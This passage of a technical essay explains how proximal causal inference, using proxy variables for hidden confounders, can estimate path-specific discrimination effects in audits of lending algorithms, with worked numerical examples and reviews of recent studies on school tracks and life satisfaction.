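This solves the first bridge equation exactly, without proxies or estimation. To find its values in group 0, the auditor runs that group's files through the program with A set to 1. The auditor still needs the proxies for h₁ and h₀, because the program contains no information about how caution affects people's savings and credit histories.

In the combined estimator, Y − h₂ is now zero for everyone in group 1, so q₂ disappears:

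h₀ + A·q₀·(h₁ − h₀) + (1 − A)·q₁·(f(1, L, M, X) − h₁)

The average of this expression converges to ψ if h₁ and h₀ are correct, if h₁ and q₀ are correct, or if q₀ and q₁ are correct. The auditor estimates four functions instead of six and no longer risks getting h₂ wrong.

Several assumptions also become unnecessary or weaker. No hidden variable can directly link savings with the score, and Z no longer has to capture U among members of group 1 with identical histories and savings. Cross-world independence now requires only that L(1) be independent of M(0, l) among people with the same U and X, though this is no easier to check.

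W may affect savings, which the general method does not allow. The equation for h₁ uses only the average of f over group 0's savings at each level of U, and W's influence on savings does not change that average. So the kind of direct effect that makes hypertension a doubtful W in the birth study would be harmless in an audit of a score. W must still be unrelated to group membership and credit history among people with the same U and X. Savings therefore must not affect W, because W would then depend on both through savings.

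If U doesn't affect group membership, the auditor can drop h₀ as well. Members of group 1 with a given X then have the same distribution of caution as everyone else with that X, so averaging h₁ over them gives the right answer. The ordinary average of their scores likewise gives E[Y(1)]. If caution differs between the groups, perhaps because of who applies for loans, the auditor needs both h₀ and a separate proximal estimate of E[Y(1)].

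The opening example has the simpler form. Suppose the auditor finds two valid yes-or-no proxies and sees the following among people in group 0 with poor histories.

| | Share with W = 1 | Share with savings |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Z = 0 | 0.275 | 0.175 |

The program approves people with poor histories only if they have savings, so the equations for h₁ are:

0.65 · h₁(1) + 0.35 · h₁(0) = 0.55

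0.275 · h₁(1) + 0.725 · h₁(0) = 0.175

The solution is h₁(1) = 0.9 and h₁(0) = −0.1. For people with good histories, h₁ is 1 because the program approves all of them. In group 1, 27.5% of people with poor histories have W = 1, so the average of h₁ among them is 0.275 × 0.9 − 0.725 × 0.1 = 0.175. This gives ψ = 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.175 = 0.67. The lender actually approves 67% of group 1, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct.

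An auditor who knows the program can still get a wrong estimate from an invalid proxy. If belonging to group 1 raised the chance of W = 1 by 10 percentage points at each level of caution, the average of h₁ among people with poor histories would be 0.275 instead of 0.175. The estimate of ψ would rise to 0.71, and the auditor would report an effect of −4 points along a path that actually has no effect.

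The derivation also covers approvals decided by a fixed cut-off, since f can be the decision instead of the score. When the outcome is repayment or a loan officer's judgment, the auditor still has to estimate h₂ from the data, and W again must have no effect on savings.

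## Proxies when the intermediate variable itself is hidden

A lender's files contain credit history, but many other intermediate confounders are constructs that nobody records directly. Socioeconomic status, a common example, plausibly depends on race and affects both savings and loan decisions, but researchers see it only through indicators such as income, education and wealth. The method of Bai and colleagues can't be used here because it requires a measured L. Two papers from 2026 use the proxies Z and W in place of L. The papers estimate different effects, so the proxies must meet different conditions in each.

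### Two bridge functions for a hidden L

Wu and colleagues, whose paper on hidden recanting witnesses came up earlier, keep the effect along A → M → Y as their target. As before, this is E[Y(1)] − ψ, where ψ = E[Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(1)))]. With the groups labeled as in the previous section, their two outcome bridge equations are:

E[Y | A=1, M, Z, X] = E[h₂(W, M, X) | A=1, M, Z, X]

E[h₂(W, M, X) | A=0, Z, X] = E[h₁(W, X) | A=0, Z, X]

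The solution to the first equation is a function of W and savings whose average, at each level of the hidden L, is group 1's approval rate. The second equation averages that function over group 0's savings, again at each level of L. To get ψ, the auditor averages h₁ over group 1's values of W, separately for each X, and then averages over X.

Group membership A may affect Z because each equation involves only one group, so a shift in Z between the groups makes no difference. The requirement on W is stricter, because the auditor learns h₂ in group 1 and uses it in group 0, then learns h₁ in group 0 and uses it in group 1. This works only if people with the same L and X have the same distribution of W in both groups, so A may affect W only through L.

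Each proxy must be unrelated to savings among people with the same L, A and X. Z must also have no effect on approval, though W can have one. The method still assumes cross-world independence, and its completeness condition now applies to L instead of U. It allows L and Y to share a hidden common cause, but not L and M, or A and any other variable in the graph.

### A worked example with hidden status

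In the following invented population, L is socioeconomic status (high or low), which the auditor cannot see, and W is whether a person has a steady job. The program approves anyone who has savings or a steady job.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share with high status | 40% | 60% |
| Savings, high status | 80% | 90% |
| Savings, low status | 20% | 30% |
| Steady job, high status | 80% | 80% |
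| Steady job, low status | 30% | 30% |

The lender approves 79.2% of group 1, and the true effect along A → M → Y is 4 percentage points. An auditor who adjusts for steady jobs in place of status gets 7.4 points. Among people without steady jobs, high status is more common in group 1 than in group 0, so the auditor counts the extra savings that come with high status as an effect of A on M.

Now suppose the lender has also surveyed its applicants about their social class. Z is 1 for those who call themselves middle class. In group 0 the auditor sees these figures:

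| | Share with a steady job | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 0.65 | 0.804 |
| Z = 0 | 0.40 | 0.544 |

As with a measured L, the auditor can take h₂ straight from the program. The shortcut, again an original observation, works here whenever the program's only inputs besides A, M and X are valid outcome-side proxies. The second equation then becomes:

0.65 · h₁(1) + 0.35 · h₁(0) = 0.804

0.40 · h₁(1) + 0.60 · h₁(0) = 0.544

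The solution is h₁(1) = 1.168 and h₁(0) = 0.128. In group 1, 60% of people have steady jobs, so ψ = 0.6 × 1.168 + 0.4 × 0.128 = 0.752, and the estimated effect is the correct 4 points.

The method fails if employers discriminate. Suppose members of group 1 are 10 points less likely to have a steady job than members of group 0 with the same status. The auditor would then estimate an effect of 11 points along A → M → Y, when the true effect is 5. A similar difference in how the two groups answer the survey question would not bias the estimate.

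### Simulations and a study of school tracks

Wu and colleagues also derive versions that use weights built from Z, and an estimator that combines them and is consistent if any one of four sets of models is correct. They tested it on simulated data with a single hidden L and two or three proxies of each kind. They ran the simulation 300 times at each sample size, drawing new coefficients each time so that the results don't depend on one particular population. The table shows the results for 1,000 people, including those from three shortcuts that use the proxies in place of L and make no other adjustment for L being hidden.

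| Method | Mean squared error, two of each proxy | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean squared error, three of each proxy | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined estimator | 0.010 | 93.0% | 0.010 | 91.7% |
| Z in place of L | 0.206 | 31.0% | 0.211 | 20.7% |
| W in place of L | 0.131 | 33.3% | 0.114 | 33.7% |
| Both in place of L | 0.146 | 24.3% | 0.142 | 22.7% |

The shortcuts' estimates were too high in some simulated populations and too low in others, so their errors averaged close to zero. Using both proxies as stand-ins for L was no better than using W alone, which matters because audits commonly add several indicators of status to a regression. The combined estimator's 95% intervals were somewhat too narrow. They covered the true value in 91.7% of 300 trials, which is further below 95% than chance would usually produce.

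The simulations used only linear relationships and valid proxies. In a linear model without interactions, the effect along A → M → Y is the same whichever group the analyst starts from. The paper's real-data study showed a very different pattern.

That study uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which has followed a group of Americans since their teens. A is 1 for students on a college-preparatory track in high school and 0 for those on a general track. M is cognitive ability, measured by a standard aptitude test, and Y is the adult hourly wage. L represents traits such as self-discipline and conformity. Z consists of lateness, absences and time spent on homework, and W consists of suspensions, fights and arrests.

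| Starting point | Effect of track on hourly wage through test scores | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| College-preparatory track | $3.18 | $1.17 to $5.20 |
| General track | −$3.47 | −$6.47 to −$0.46 |

Both intervals exclude zero, but the estimates have opposite signs. Wu and colleagues suggest a mismatch, in which better test scores lower wages if a student's other traits stay at the level of the general track. Clever but undisciplined workers may indeed have more conflicts and leave more jobs. Still, it is surprising that the same change in scores adds about $3 an hour in one setting and takes away more than $3 in the other. A failure of the assumptions could also produce this pattern.

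There is some reason to suspect that these proxies violate the required assumptions. Students who skip class or do little homework probably learn less, whatever their underlying discipline, so Z may affect test scores. Suspension also keeps students out of class, which could lower their scores and directly connects W with the absences in Z. The two tracks may differ in peers and in how strictly teachers punish fighting, in which case A affects W through paths other than L.

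Timing is another problem. According to the National Longitudinal Surveys, most participants took the aptitude test between the summer of 1997 and the spring of 1998. NORC's *National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997* gives their birth years as 1980 to 1984, so the youngest were 14 at most when they took the test, and few of them could have started high school. Their later track cannot have raised their scores, but their scores may well have influenced which track they joined.

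### An interventional effect with a hidden L

Zhang, Shan and Li (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, address the same gap in the data but choose an interventional effect, based on random draws of the mediator. They avoid path-specific effects because those are defined using L(0) and L(1), whereas the interventional effect refers only to M and its distribution. When L is credit history, one can at least picture both records. It is much less clear what a person's socioeconomic status would have been if they had belonged to another race, especially when their actual status can't be measured.

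This choice also makes the estimation simpler. For each group a, the analyst solves one bridge equation:

E[Y | A=a, M, Z, X] = E[hₐ(W, M, X) | A=a, M, Z, X]

The average outcome when people belong to group a but draw their mediator from group a′ is then

E[Y(a, G(a′))] = Σ hₐ(w, m, x) · P(w | A=a, x) · P(m | A=a′, x) · P(x)

The analyst applies group 1's bridge function only to group 1's values of W, so the function doesn't have to hold in the other group. The method therefore allows A to affect both proxies directly. If some intermediate confounders are measured, the analyst includes them in the bridge function and averages over them together with W.

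| | Wu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Effect along A → M → Y | Interventional direct and indirect effects |
| May A affect Z directly? | Yes | Yes |
| May A affect W directly? | No | Yes |
| May Z affect M directly? | No | Yes |
| May W affect Y directly? | Yes | Yes |
| May W and M be related, given L, A and X? | No | No |
| Cross-world independence | Required | Not required |

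Despite these advantages, L is still vague. The analyst must still assume that L and the measured variables together account for all the confounding between M and Y, and that L is the only other link between Z and W. An analyst who can't say what a person's status is will have trouble defending either assumption. The target also has the weakness Miles identified, because an interventional effect can be nonzero even when no individual's outcome depends on a change in M.

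An auditor of a known program may not need the proxies for this target. In the worked example, 66% of group 1 and 44% of group 0 have savings, and 40% of group 1 need savings because they have no steady job. The interventional indirect effect is therefore 0.4 × 0.22, or 8.8 points, and every number in the calculation comes from the lender's files and program. The calculation doesn't require the hidden status because the program responds only to recorded inputs. This holds if savings don't affect the other inputs and nothing hidden links group membership with any of them. The drawback is that 8.8 points is more than twice the effect along A → M → Y.

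In simulations with 1,000 people, the combined estimator of Zhang and colleagues had coverage between 95% and 97%, including when they deliberately gave some of the models the wrong form. A machine-learning version reached 94% to 96% in more complicated data with 250 to 1,000 people. The proxies in the first set of simulations were quite informative, because the hidden confounder explained half of the variation that remained in each proxy after adjusting for the measured variables.

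### Race, discrimination and life satisfaction

Zhang and colleagues applied the method to the 2020 wave of the Health and Retirement Study, a US survey of people aged 50 and over. Their sample had 4,090 people, 865 Black and 3,225 white. A is 1 for Black respondents, and Y is the average score on a life-satisfaction scale from 1 to 7. X contains age, gender and marital status. The hidden L is socioeconomic status, and they also treat highest degree and self-reported health as measured intermediate confounders.

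M is everyday discrimination. *Dyadic discrimination and mental well-being among older Americans* describes the survey's six questions, answered on a scale from 1 ("almost every day") to 6 ("never"). Zhang and colleagues set M to 0 if a person's average was above 5, which means less than once a year, and to 1 otherwise. Someone who faces discrimination a few times a year therefore gets the same value as someone who faces it every week. If, among respondents with M = 1, Black respondents face discrimination more often than white respondents, part of its effect will be counted in the direct effect.

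The researchers used the mother's or father's years of education as Z and either total wealth or wealth excluding housing as W, which makes four pairs. The machine-learning estimates, in points on the satisfaction scale, were:

| Z | W | Indirect effect (95% interval) | Direct effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother's education | Total wealth | −0.025 (−0.057 to 0.007) | −0.314 (−0.450 to −0.178) |
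| Father's education | Total wealth | −0.046 (−0.077 to −0.016) | −0.287 (−0.427 to −0.148) |
| Mother's education | Non-housing wealth | −0.026 (−0.058 to 0.006) | −0.288 (−0.415 to −0.162) |
| Father's education | Non-housing wealth | −0.032 (−0.064 to 0.000) | −0.295 (−0.428 to −0.161) |

All four intervals for the direct effect exclude zero. For the indirect effect, only the interval for the pair with father's education and total wealth clearly excludes zero, and the last interval ends at zero to three decimal places. Zhang and colleagues call the indirect effect "modest yet non-negligible". It makes up 7% to 14% of the combined effect, depending on the pair, but the evidence for it is weak because two of the four intervals clearly include zero.

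The parametric version gave similar estimates but far larger standard errors, up to 2.09 for the direct effect. With mother's education and total wealth, the interval for that effect ran from −4.36 to 3.84 on a scale where the largest possible difference is 6. Of the eight parametric intervals, only the one for the direct effect with father's education and total wealth excluded zero.

Zhang and colleagues think the contrast shows that the real relationships are too complex for the parametric models. Weak proxies could also explain it. *Simultaneous Inference for Proximal Causal Learning with Weak Proxies* (2026) points out that such proxies amplify sampling error in both kinds of bridge function. Replacing mother's education with father's cut the largest standard error from 2.09 to 0.10, although the two variables measure nearly the same thing. In the simulations, which had a quarter as many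 people, no parametric estimate had a standard error above 0.08.

The machine-learning version has small standard errors, but these can occur even when the proxies contain little information about L, because the method stabilizes its estimates by penalizing bridge functions that vary too much. If the stability comes mostly from this penalty, the intervals may be too narrow.

### Whether these proxies meet their conditions

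W must be unrelated to discrimination among people with the same status, race and other measured characteristics. Zhang and colleagues assume that status fully explains the association between wealth and discrimination. This assumption could fail in at least two ways. *Financial-related discrimination and socioeconomic inequalities in psychological well-being related measures* found that the poorest older adults were more likely than the richest to report discrimination related to money, so wealth itself may affect how people treat someone. Discrimination by employers or lenders can also reduce a person's wealth over a lifetime, which would violate the method's requirement that M have no effect on W.

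Parents' education must affect life satisfaction, and be linked with wealth, only through status and the measured variables. But educated parents often have more to leave their children, and an inheritance adds to wealth directly. Parents' education may also shape childhood health or family relationships, affecting satisfaction decades later in ways that have little to do with money or status.

One could reply that inheritance is part of socioeconomic status, so the path from parents' education to wealth does run through L. Whether this reply succeeds depends on whether status causes its indicators or is made up of them. Both methods model L as a hidden cause of its indicators, as an infection causes a fever and a cough. Psychologists call this a *reflective* model. In a *formative* model, the indicators make up the construct, as the prices of goods make up a price index.

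Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, argues that the formative model fits status better. On this view, people have high status because they have money and education, rather than acquiring money and education because they have high status. Antonoplis reviewed 152 psychology articles and found 147 different ways of measuring status. About 80% of the articles gave no theoretical definition of it. The choice of indicator can reverse a result. In 2016, for example, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, but those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton.

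The formative model is a serious problem for proximal methods, which require Z and W to be unrelated among people with the same status. Suppose status is one point for a degree plus one point for owning a home. People with one point have either a degree or a home but not both, so the two indicators are perfectly related among them. Less extreme indices have the same problem. Among people with the same total, more wealth means less of something else, such as income or occupational prestige, and parents' education probably predicts those other components too.

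Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, takes the less absolute view that the right model for status depends on how a researcher defines it and for what purpose. An analyst could define L as a position in a social hierarchy that gives people access to money and schooling. That definition might justify the proxies, but the analyst would need to defend it before looking at the data, since Kruasom warns that a good statistical fit can't establish the direction of causation.

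Alternatively, the analyst could treat L as a list of conditions instead of a single construct. Wealth, which the survey measured, would then be one of the measured intermediate confounders, and the hidden part would be variables such as lifetime income and occupation. This is more natural, but it leaves the study without its W. Z would also have to capture several hidden variables at once, which a single number for one parent's schooling is unlikely to do.

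An analyst with enough indicators can partly test the reflective model. If one hidden variable is the only link between a set of indicators and the rest of the world, every other variable must be related to the indicators in fixed proportions, and *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation* (VanderWeele and Vansteelandt, 2022) bases its test on this fact. For example, if income reflects status twice as strongly as home value does, the racial gap in income must be twice the gap in home value, with both measured in standard deviations. If the home value gap is more than half the income gap, at least one of the two indicators has a link with race that bypasses status.

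This could be useful for the method of Wu and colleagues, because such a link between A and W would bias its result. However, the test assumes linear relationships, and it can reject the model but never confirm it. When VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to the Satisfaction with Life Scale and later deaths, they found strong evidence against a single underlying variable. Zhang and colleagues use the same scale as their outcome. That evidence doesn't mean an estimated effect on the average score is biased, but it makes it less clear that the score represents one thing called life satisfaction.

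The agreement between the four proxy pairs weakly supports the estimates. Total wealth includes non-housing wealth, and mothers and fathers tend to have similar levels of education, so all four pairs probably share the same faults.

### A hidden L together with a hidden cause of A

Both methods assume that nothing unmeasured affects both A and the mediators or the outcome. In the life-satisfaction study, the choice of Z casts doubt on this assumption. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* notes that socioeconomic position in adulthood is usually a mediator of the effect of race, but that position at birth may confound that effect because of earlier social and historical processes. Parents' education describes position near birth. If it is a confounder, it belongs in X, and any early family circumstances it doesn't capture are hidden causes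 that neither method can handle.

The school-track study has a similar gap. Children who are already self-disciplined are probably more likely to enter the college-preparatory track, so discipline is a cause of A as well as a possible result of it. Zhang and colleagues leave the combination of a hidden intermediate confounder and hidden confounding of A for future research.

Related methods address parts of this problem. Guo, Wen and Shpitser (2026), in *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding*, allow any hidden common cause of A and Y, and use proxies for hidden confounders of the mediator. But their method needs a *front-door* structure, in which A affects Y only through the mediator. In lending, group membership would have to affect approval only through savings, which isn't the case if L has its own path to approval.

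An auditor who wants to know how much of a disparity runs through socioeconomic status as a whole can treat status as the mediator M and no longer has to separate it from savings. *Causal Inference with Hidden Mediators* (Ghassami, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses proxies for a hidden mediator to identify direct and indirect effects, provided there is no unmeasured confounding. Its approach also allows hidden confounding of A and Y if the target is the population intervention effect used in the study of hazardous drinking. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* (2023) gives bounds instead of a single value when the proxies may not vary enough with the hidden mediator.

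None of these methods isolates A → M → Y when L is hidden and A has hidden causes. Audit data can easily have both problems, even if race and sex have no causes in the auditor's graph, because selection into the applicant pool can link group membership with traits the lender never records.

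## Whether usable proxies exist in a fairness audit

Whether confounding proxies can help an auditor depends on how the auditor classifies the two paths through credit history, L. The table covers the case where L is in the lender's files.

| | Every common cause measured | U unmeasured |
|---|---|---|
| Both paths through L fair, or both unfair | The records determine the effect without proxies | The records may not determine the effect, but two valid proxies can restore it |
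| One path through L fair, the other unfair | The records do not determine the effect, and there is no hidden confounder for proxies to replace | Perfect proxies would only move the auditor one cell to the left |

The natural indirect effect through savings also belongs in the bottom row. Zhang and colleagues note that intermediate confounders generally make natural effects unidentifiable "whether or not the confounders are measured".

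### Why proxies cannot repair a split

Suppose the auditor could observe financial caution perfectly. In this version of the kite example, half of all people are cautious, group membership affects savings and approval only through credit history, and the lender approves anyone who has savings or a good credit history.

| | Good history in group 0 | Good history in group 1 | Savings after a good history | Savings after a poor history |
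|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Not cautious | 20% | 40% | 70% | 10% |

The effect along A → L → M → Y comes only from people whose history would be poor in group 0 and good in group 1. At either level of caution, their chance of having savings rises by 60 percentage points, and the records are compatible with any share of such people from 20% to 40%. The effect is therefore between 0.12 and 0.24, even though the auditor knows exactly how cautious everyone is.

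Actual proxies may not achieve even that, because a bridge function recovers only averages over U, while these limits depend on how common good histories are at each level of caution.

An exception arises if group membership and U together completely determine credit history. L(0) and L(1) would then be fixed for everyone with the same U, so there would be no joint distribution to find. A weaker condition is enough: L(0) and L(1) need only be independent among people with the same U, which would make the effect 0.19 in the example. By an original derivation, an auditor who knows the program could then estimate the effect from valid proxies, using two bridge functions. The first, learned in group 0, averages the program's decisions over L(0) at each level of savings. The second, learned in group 1, averages the result over the savings that follow from L(1).

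Neither version is easy to believe. Layoffs and illnesses also damage credit histories, and many would happen to a person whichever group they belonged to, so U would have to include them and the proxies would have to capture them. Complete determination also conflicts with Bai and colleagues' requirement that people with any given U could have any credit history.

A score that adds separate terms for L and M is a more useful exception. The audit then doesn't need the joint distribution, just as it didn't without hidden confounding, and valid proxies can correct for a U that affects both history and savings.

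### Why W is harder to find than Z

In an audit of a known score, W must be unrelated to group membership and credit history among people with the same U and X, so W can differ between groups only because U or X does. The conditions on Z apply only among people with the same U, X and group, so Z can differ between groups for any reason.

Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025) point out in *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* that W is often the easier of the two proxies to find in ordinary studies. Researchers can use an earlier measurement of the outcome. For example, one study of vaccination among older people used hospital admissions before the flu season.

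An auditor of race or sex discrimination has no equivalent, because a person's race and sex come before any financial record of them. Most facts about an applicant come after years in which group membership could have affected schooling, work, housing and health. Facts about the parents are older, but the parents were usually the same race as the applicant, and it affected them too.

Records made after the decision may also be unusable as proxies. The appendix to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), which applies proximal inference to gene-editing experiments, requires that the outcome not affect W, because the treatment could otherwise affect W through the outcome. A lender therefore can't use a customer's behavior after the loan decision as W if the decision could have affected that behavior.

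An auditor might try to justify using W by counting whatever connects it with race as part of U. Bai and colleagues include violence, racism and discrimination in U. They can do this because their A is prenatal care, and these experiences may come before it. When A is race, experiences of racism are largely consequences of A, so they are hidden intermediate confounders. The auditor then needs the methods for a hidden L and separate assumptions about the proxies.

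### Five candidates

The table assesses five possible proxies for financial caution. Each entry is a judgment about what probably affects what, and an auditor who knows the applicants better could judge differently.

| Candidate | As W, audit of race | As W, audit of sex | As Z, either audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents' education | Fails: race affected the parents' schooling | Unrelated to sex at birth, but fails if educated parents help with debts | Fails if educated parents give their children money |
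| Current neighborhood | Fails: segregation | Doubtful: pay affects where people can live | Fails: local rents affect savings |
| Wealth | Fails: inheritance and pay | Fails: pay | Fails: wealth includes savings |
| Childhood address | Fails: earlier segregation | Unrelated to sex at birth, but local banks and jobs may affect credit history | Fails if local schools and jobs affect savings |
| Library record of returning books on time | Possible if both groups have equal access to libraries | Possible | Possible if W comes from a different source |

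How well parents' education works as a proxy depends heavily on the protected attribute. In the general population a child's sex is close to random, so the parents of boys and girls should have similar schooling. That similarity doesn't solve the problem with credit history, since a parent with a good salary can pay off a child's overdue bill. In an audit of race, parents' education fails even the first requirement, that it be similar across groups. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) gives a related warning that neighborhood, occupation and educational attainment may reflect broader social processes "without being equivalent to them".

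A candidate proxy that fails may still be worth recording. If parents' education affects credit history and savings, it is a measured confounder and belongs in X. Including it can make the remaining U less important. Wealth and current neighborhood don't belong in X, because group membership affects both.

The library record is the best of these proxies because returning a book costs nothing and lenders presumably never see the record. It could still fail if one group lives farther from a library or works less predictable hours. It is also likely to be weak, since many people who forget their library books are careful with money, and weak proxies magnify every error, as the budgeting example showed. Auditors generally face this tradeoff, because records closely tied to money are more informative about financial caution than records that have little to do with it, but are also more likely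 to violate the conditions, and probably do.

Z and W also need to come from different sources. Two records from the same banking app would both reflect how often someone uses the app, so they would be correlated even among equally cautious people.

### Checking the model's inputs

An auditor can check one condition, that Z must not be an input to the model, without knowing anything about U. The method uses Z to compare groups of people who differ in caution. If the model uses Z directly, their scores also differ because of Z itself, and the bridge function will wrongly attribute that difference to caution.

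W may be an input, because the first bridge function, h₂, is already a function of W.

The lender's list of inputs should show whether Z can affect the score, provided the auditor also checks how the lender calculates each input. A model that never receives a customer's newsletter record may still receive a "customer engagement" figure that includes it. An auditor with access to the whole pipeline can change Z in a sample of files and see whether any score changes.

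Passing this check doesn't make Z valid, since Z could still affect savings or credit history. The check may also exclude the best candidates for Z, because a lender that wants accurate predictions has good reason to use any record that is informative about financial caution. The records left over may be the ones the lender found uninformative.

### One pair of proxies for many causes

Categorical proxies need at least as many categories as U. This requirement is easy to meet if U is caution with two levels. But the hidden causes of credit history and savings could include caution, family support, health, local job losses and immigration history. If each is recorded as yes or no, these five causes have 32 combinations, so Z and W would each need at least 32 categories unless some combinations never occur or make no difference.

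The auditor could build each such proxy by combining five yes-or-no records. Every record would then have to meet the conditions, and the combinations would have to be informative about different parts of U. Adding father's education to mother's education, for example, increases the number of categories but may add little new information. Similarly, for continuous variables, the single-proxy method of Vollmer and colleagues requires a proxy with at least as many dimensions as U.

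Sample size is another limit. Suppose a lender has 10,000 files from group 0, spread evenly over five grades of credit history, so that each grade has 2,000. Two proxies with 32 categories each have 1,024 combinations, which leaves about two files per combination within a grade. A simple model for the bridge functions would still produce an estimate, but the estimate would depend mostly on the model's assumptions rather than the data.

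### What the data can reveal

No test can establish that a pair of proxies is valid. *Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* describes two assumptions as untestable: completeness, and the independence of W and the treatment given U. It says the second must rest on expert knowledge. But an auditor can check some consequences of the assumptions.

The auditor can run one check on the assumptions when Z has more categories than W. In the earlier example of a known lending program, the auditor learned h₁ from people in group 0 with poor histories and found h₁(1) = 0.9 and h₁(0) = −0.1. Suppose Z has a third category, in which half the people have W = 1. The savings rate in that category should be 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 40%. If it is 50%, at least one assumption is wrong, perhaps because Z affects savings or because U has more than two levels.

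This check can't detect the most likely fault in an audit. All its figures come from group 0, so they would be the same whether or not group membership affected W.

The auditor can look for that fault by comparing the groups. If U is equally common in both groups, a valid W must also be equally common in both among people with the same X. In the earlier example, where the auditor used an invalid W and found a false effect of −4 points, a simple comparison would have shown W = 1 for 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0. But cautious people may be more likely to apply for loans in one group than in the other. A valid W would then differ between the groups too, and the auditor couldn't tell whether the difference came from an invalid W or from who applied.

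A placebo test is another option. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) tests whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not predict. If it doesn't, the claim that the algorithm measures the intended thing is in doubt. The paper compares this test to a negative control, where a researcher looks for an association that should be absent if a study's assumptions hold.

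An auditor with two candidates for W can test them by treating the second as an outcome and using the first to estimate the effect of group membership on it. The estimated effect should be zero if both are valid. However, in a linear model it will also be zero if group membership shifts both candidates in proportion to how strongly they depend on U. Two records affected by the same discrimination could therefore pass the test.

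### Methods for doubtful proxies

Several recent methods let an analyst include some invalid candidates. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* uses linear models. After adjustment for the treatment, a valid Z is related to the outcome only through U, so its coefficient for the outcome should be its coefficient for W times a multiple that is the same for every valid candidate. Suppose four candidates have coefficients of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for W and of 1, 2, 3 and 8 for the outcome. The multiple is 1 for the first three and 2 for the fourth, which makes the fourth suspect. If the outcome coefficients are 1, 2, 6 and 8 instead, the multiple is 1 for two candidates and 2 for the other two, and the analyst can't tell from the data which pair is valid.

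The method uses LASSO, a form of regression that sets small coefficients to zero, to pick out the candidates with no direct effect on the outcome. It then treats the rest as ordinary covariates.

In the method of Yu and colleagues, the analyst specifies a minimum number of valid candidates, which can be less than half. The method gives the right answer if at least that many are valid, and it doesn't try to identify the invalid ones. The analyst can repeat the calculation with different minimums. The answer should stay the same as long as the minimum is no higher than the true number, so a sudden change is a warning that the minimum may be too high.

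This mostly helps with the easier half of an auditor's problem, because Yu and colleagues assume that W is valid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* also has a version that handles invalid candidates for W by taking a median. But a median is little use if group membership affects most of the candidates, as race probably does. Jung's method requires all the proxies to precede the treatment, which rules out nearly everything in a lender's files.

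#### Bounds from imperfect proxies

*Partial Identification of Causal Effects Using Proxy Variables* gives bounds on total effects that need only one valid proxy. In the budgeting course example, the auditor can use newsletter reading and does not need the insurance records. Among borrowers who took the course, 62% of newsletter readers and 42% of non-readers paid on time. If newsletter reading is a valid Z, and non-negative weights built from it could make up for the differences in caution, then between 42% and 62% of the borrowers who did not take the course would have paid on time with it. Half of all borrowers took the course and 58% of them paid on time, so if everyone had taken it, between 50% and 60% of all borrowers would have paid on time, a range that includes the true value of 50%.

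A further result allows the treatment to affect W and allows Z to affect the outcome. The two proxies must still be unrelated among people with the same values of the treatment, U and X, and suitable bridge functions must exist. The result therefore permits the fault that an auditor should worry about most, but it gives a much wider range, from 46% to 79% for the same borrowers with both proxies.

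These bounds are for total effects and for some settings with a hidden mediator. An auditor would need to extend them to bound the effect along A → M → Y.

#### How wrong a proxy would have to be

*A regression-based approach for bidirectional proximal causal inference* (2025) offers a sensitivity analysis for invalid proxies, with two numbers that measure the direct effects of Z on the outcome and of W on the treatment. The first is relevant to an audit of repayment, or of a model with undisclosed inputs. The second is less useful, because no financial record can change someone's race. An auditor needs a number for the effect of group membership on W.

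In the example of the known program, each percentage point by which group 1 is more likely to have W = 1, at the same level of caution, moves the estimated effect by −0.4 points. An auditor who finds −4 points can therefore report that a 10-point difference would explain the whole result and a 5-point difference half of it. This is an original calculation, and the factor of 0.4 applies only to these records, but an auditor could calculate the factor for any dataset by changing W and repeating the estimate.

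Without such an analysis, an auditor has little reason to prefer a proximal estimate to a conventional one. *Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) compares proximal inference with other strategies when their assumptions fail, and concludes that proximal inference is "no panacea".

### Whether anyone has done this

No published audit of a deployed model appears to have used proximal path-specific methods by early December 2026. The applications described so far concern prenatal care, school tracks and life satisfaction, and none of their outcomes is the output of a program.

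The closest precedent is probably *Detecting clinician implicit biases in diagnoses using proximal causal inference* (Liu, Altman and Syrgkanis, 2025). They looked for bias in clinicians' diagnoses using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They used observational data because, they argue, existing tests of implicit bias require controlled experiments and measure individual attitudes, not what happens to patients. Someone auditing a lender for discrimination could give much the same reason.

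A deployed model would be easier to audit than a clinician's judgment because the program supplies h₂, but finding W would still be difficult.

Audits are lacking partly because Bai and colleagues' method dates from May 2026. Even so, they may not follow quickly, because a lender's own files rarely contain two records that meet the conditions, and an outside auditor may not be able to collect others.

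### What an audit report should disclose

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes measures that would make it harder for an institution to present a doubtful causal estimate as a clear finding. Lenders would commit to a causal graph before deploying a model, with every path marked as allowed or disallowed. Each decision would carry a cryptographic fingerprint of the graph, so the lender couldn't quietly change the graph later. Auditors would report their results under several assumed strengths of hidden confounding.

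A prior commitment would stop anyone from re-sorting the paths after learning which effects are easy to estimate. It would also let a regulator look for recanting witnesses before deployment, to find out whether a lender's own standard can be evaluated. Kareem and Çeliktaş don't propose this check.

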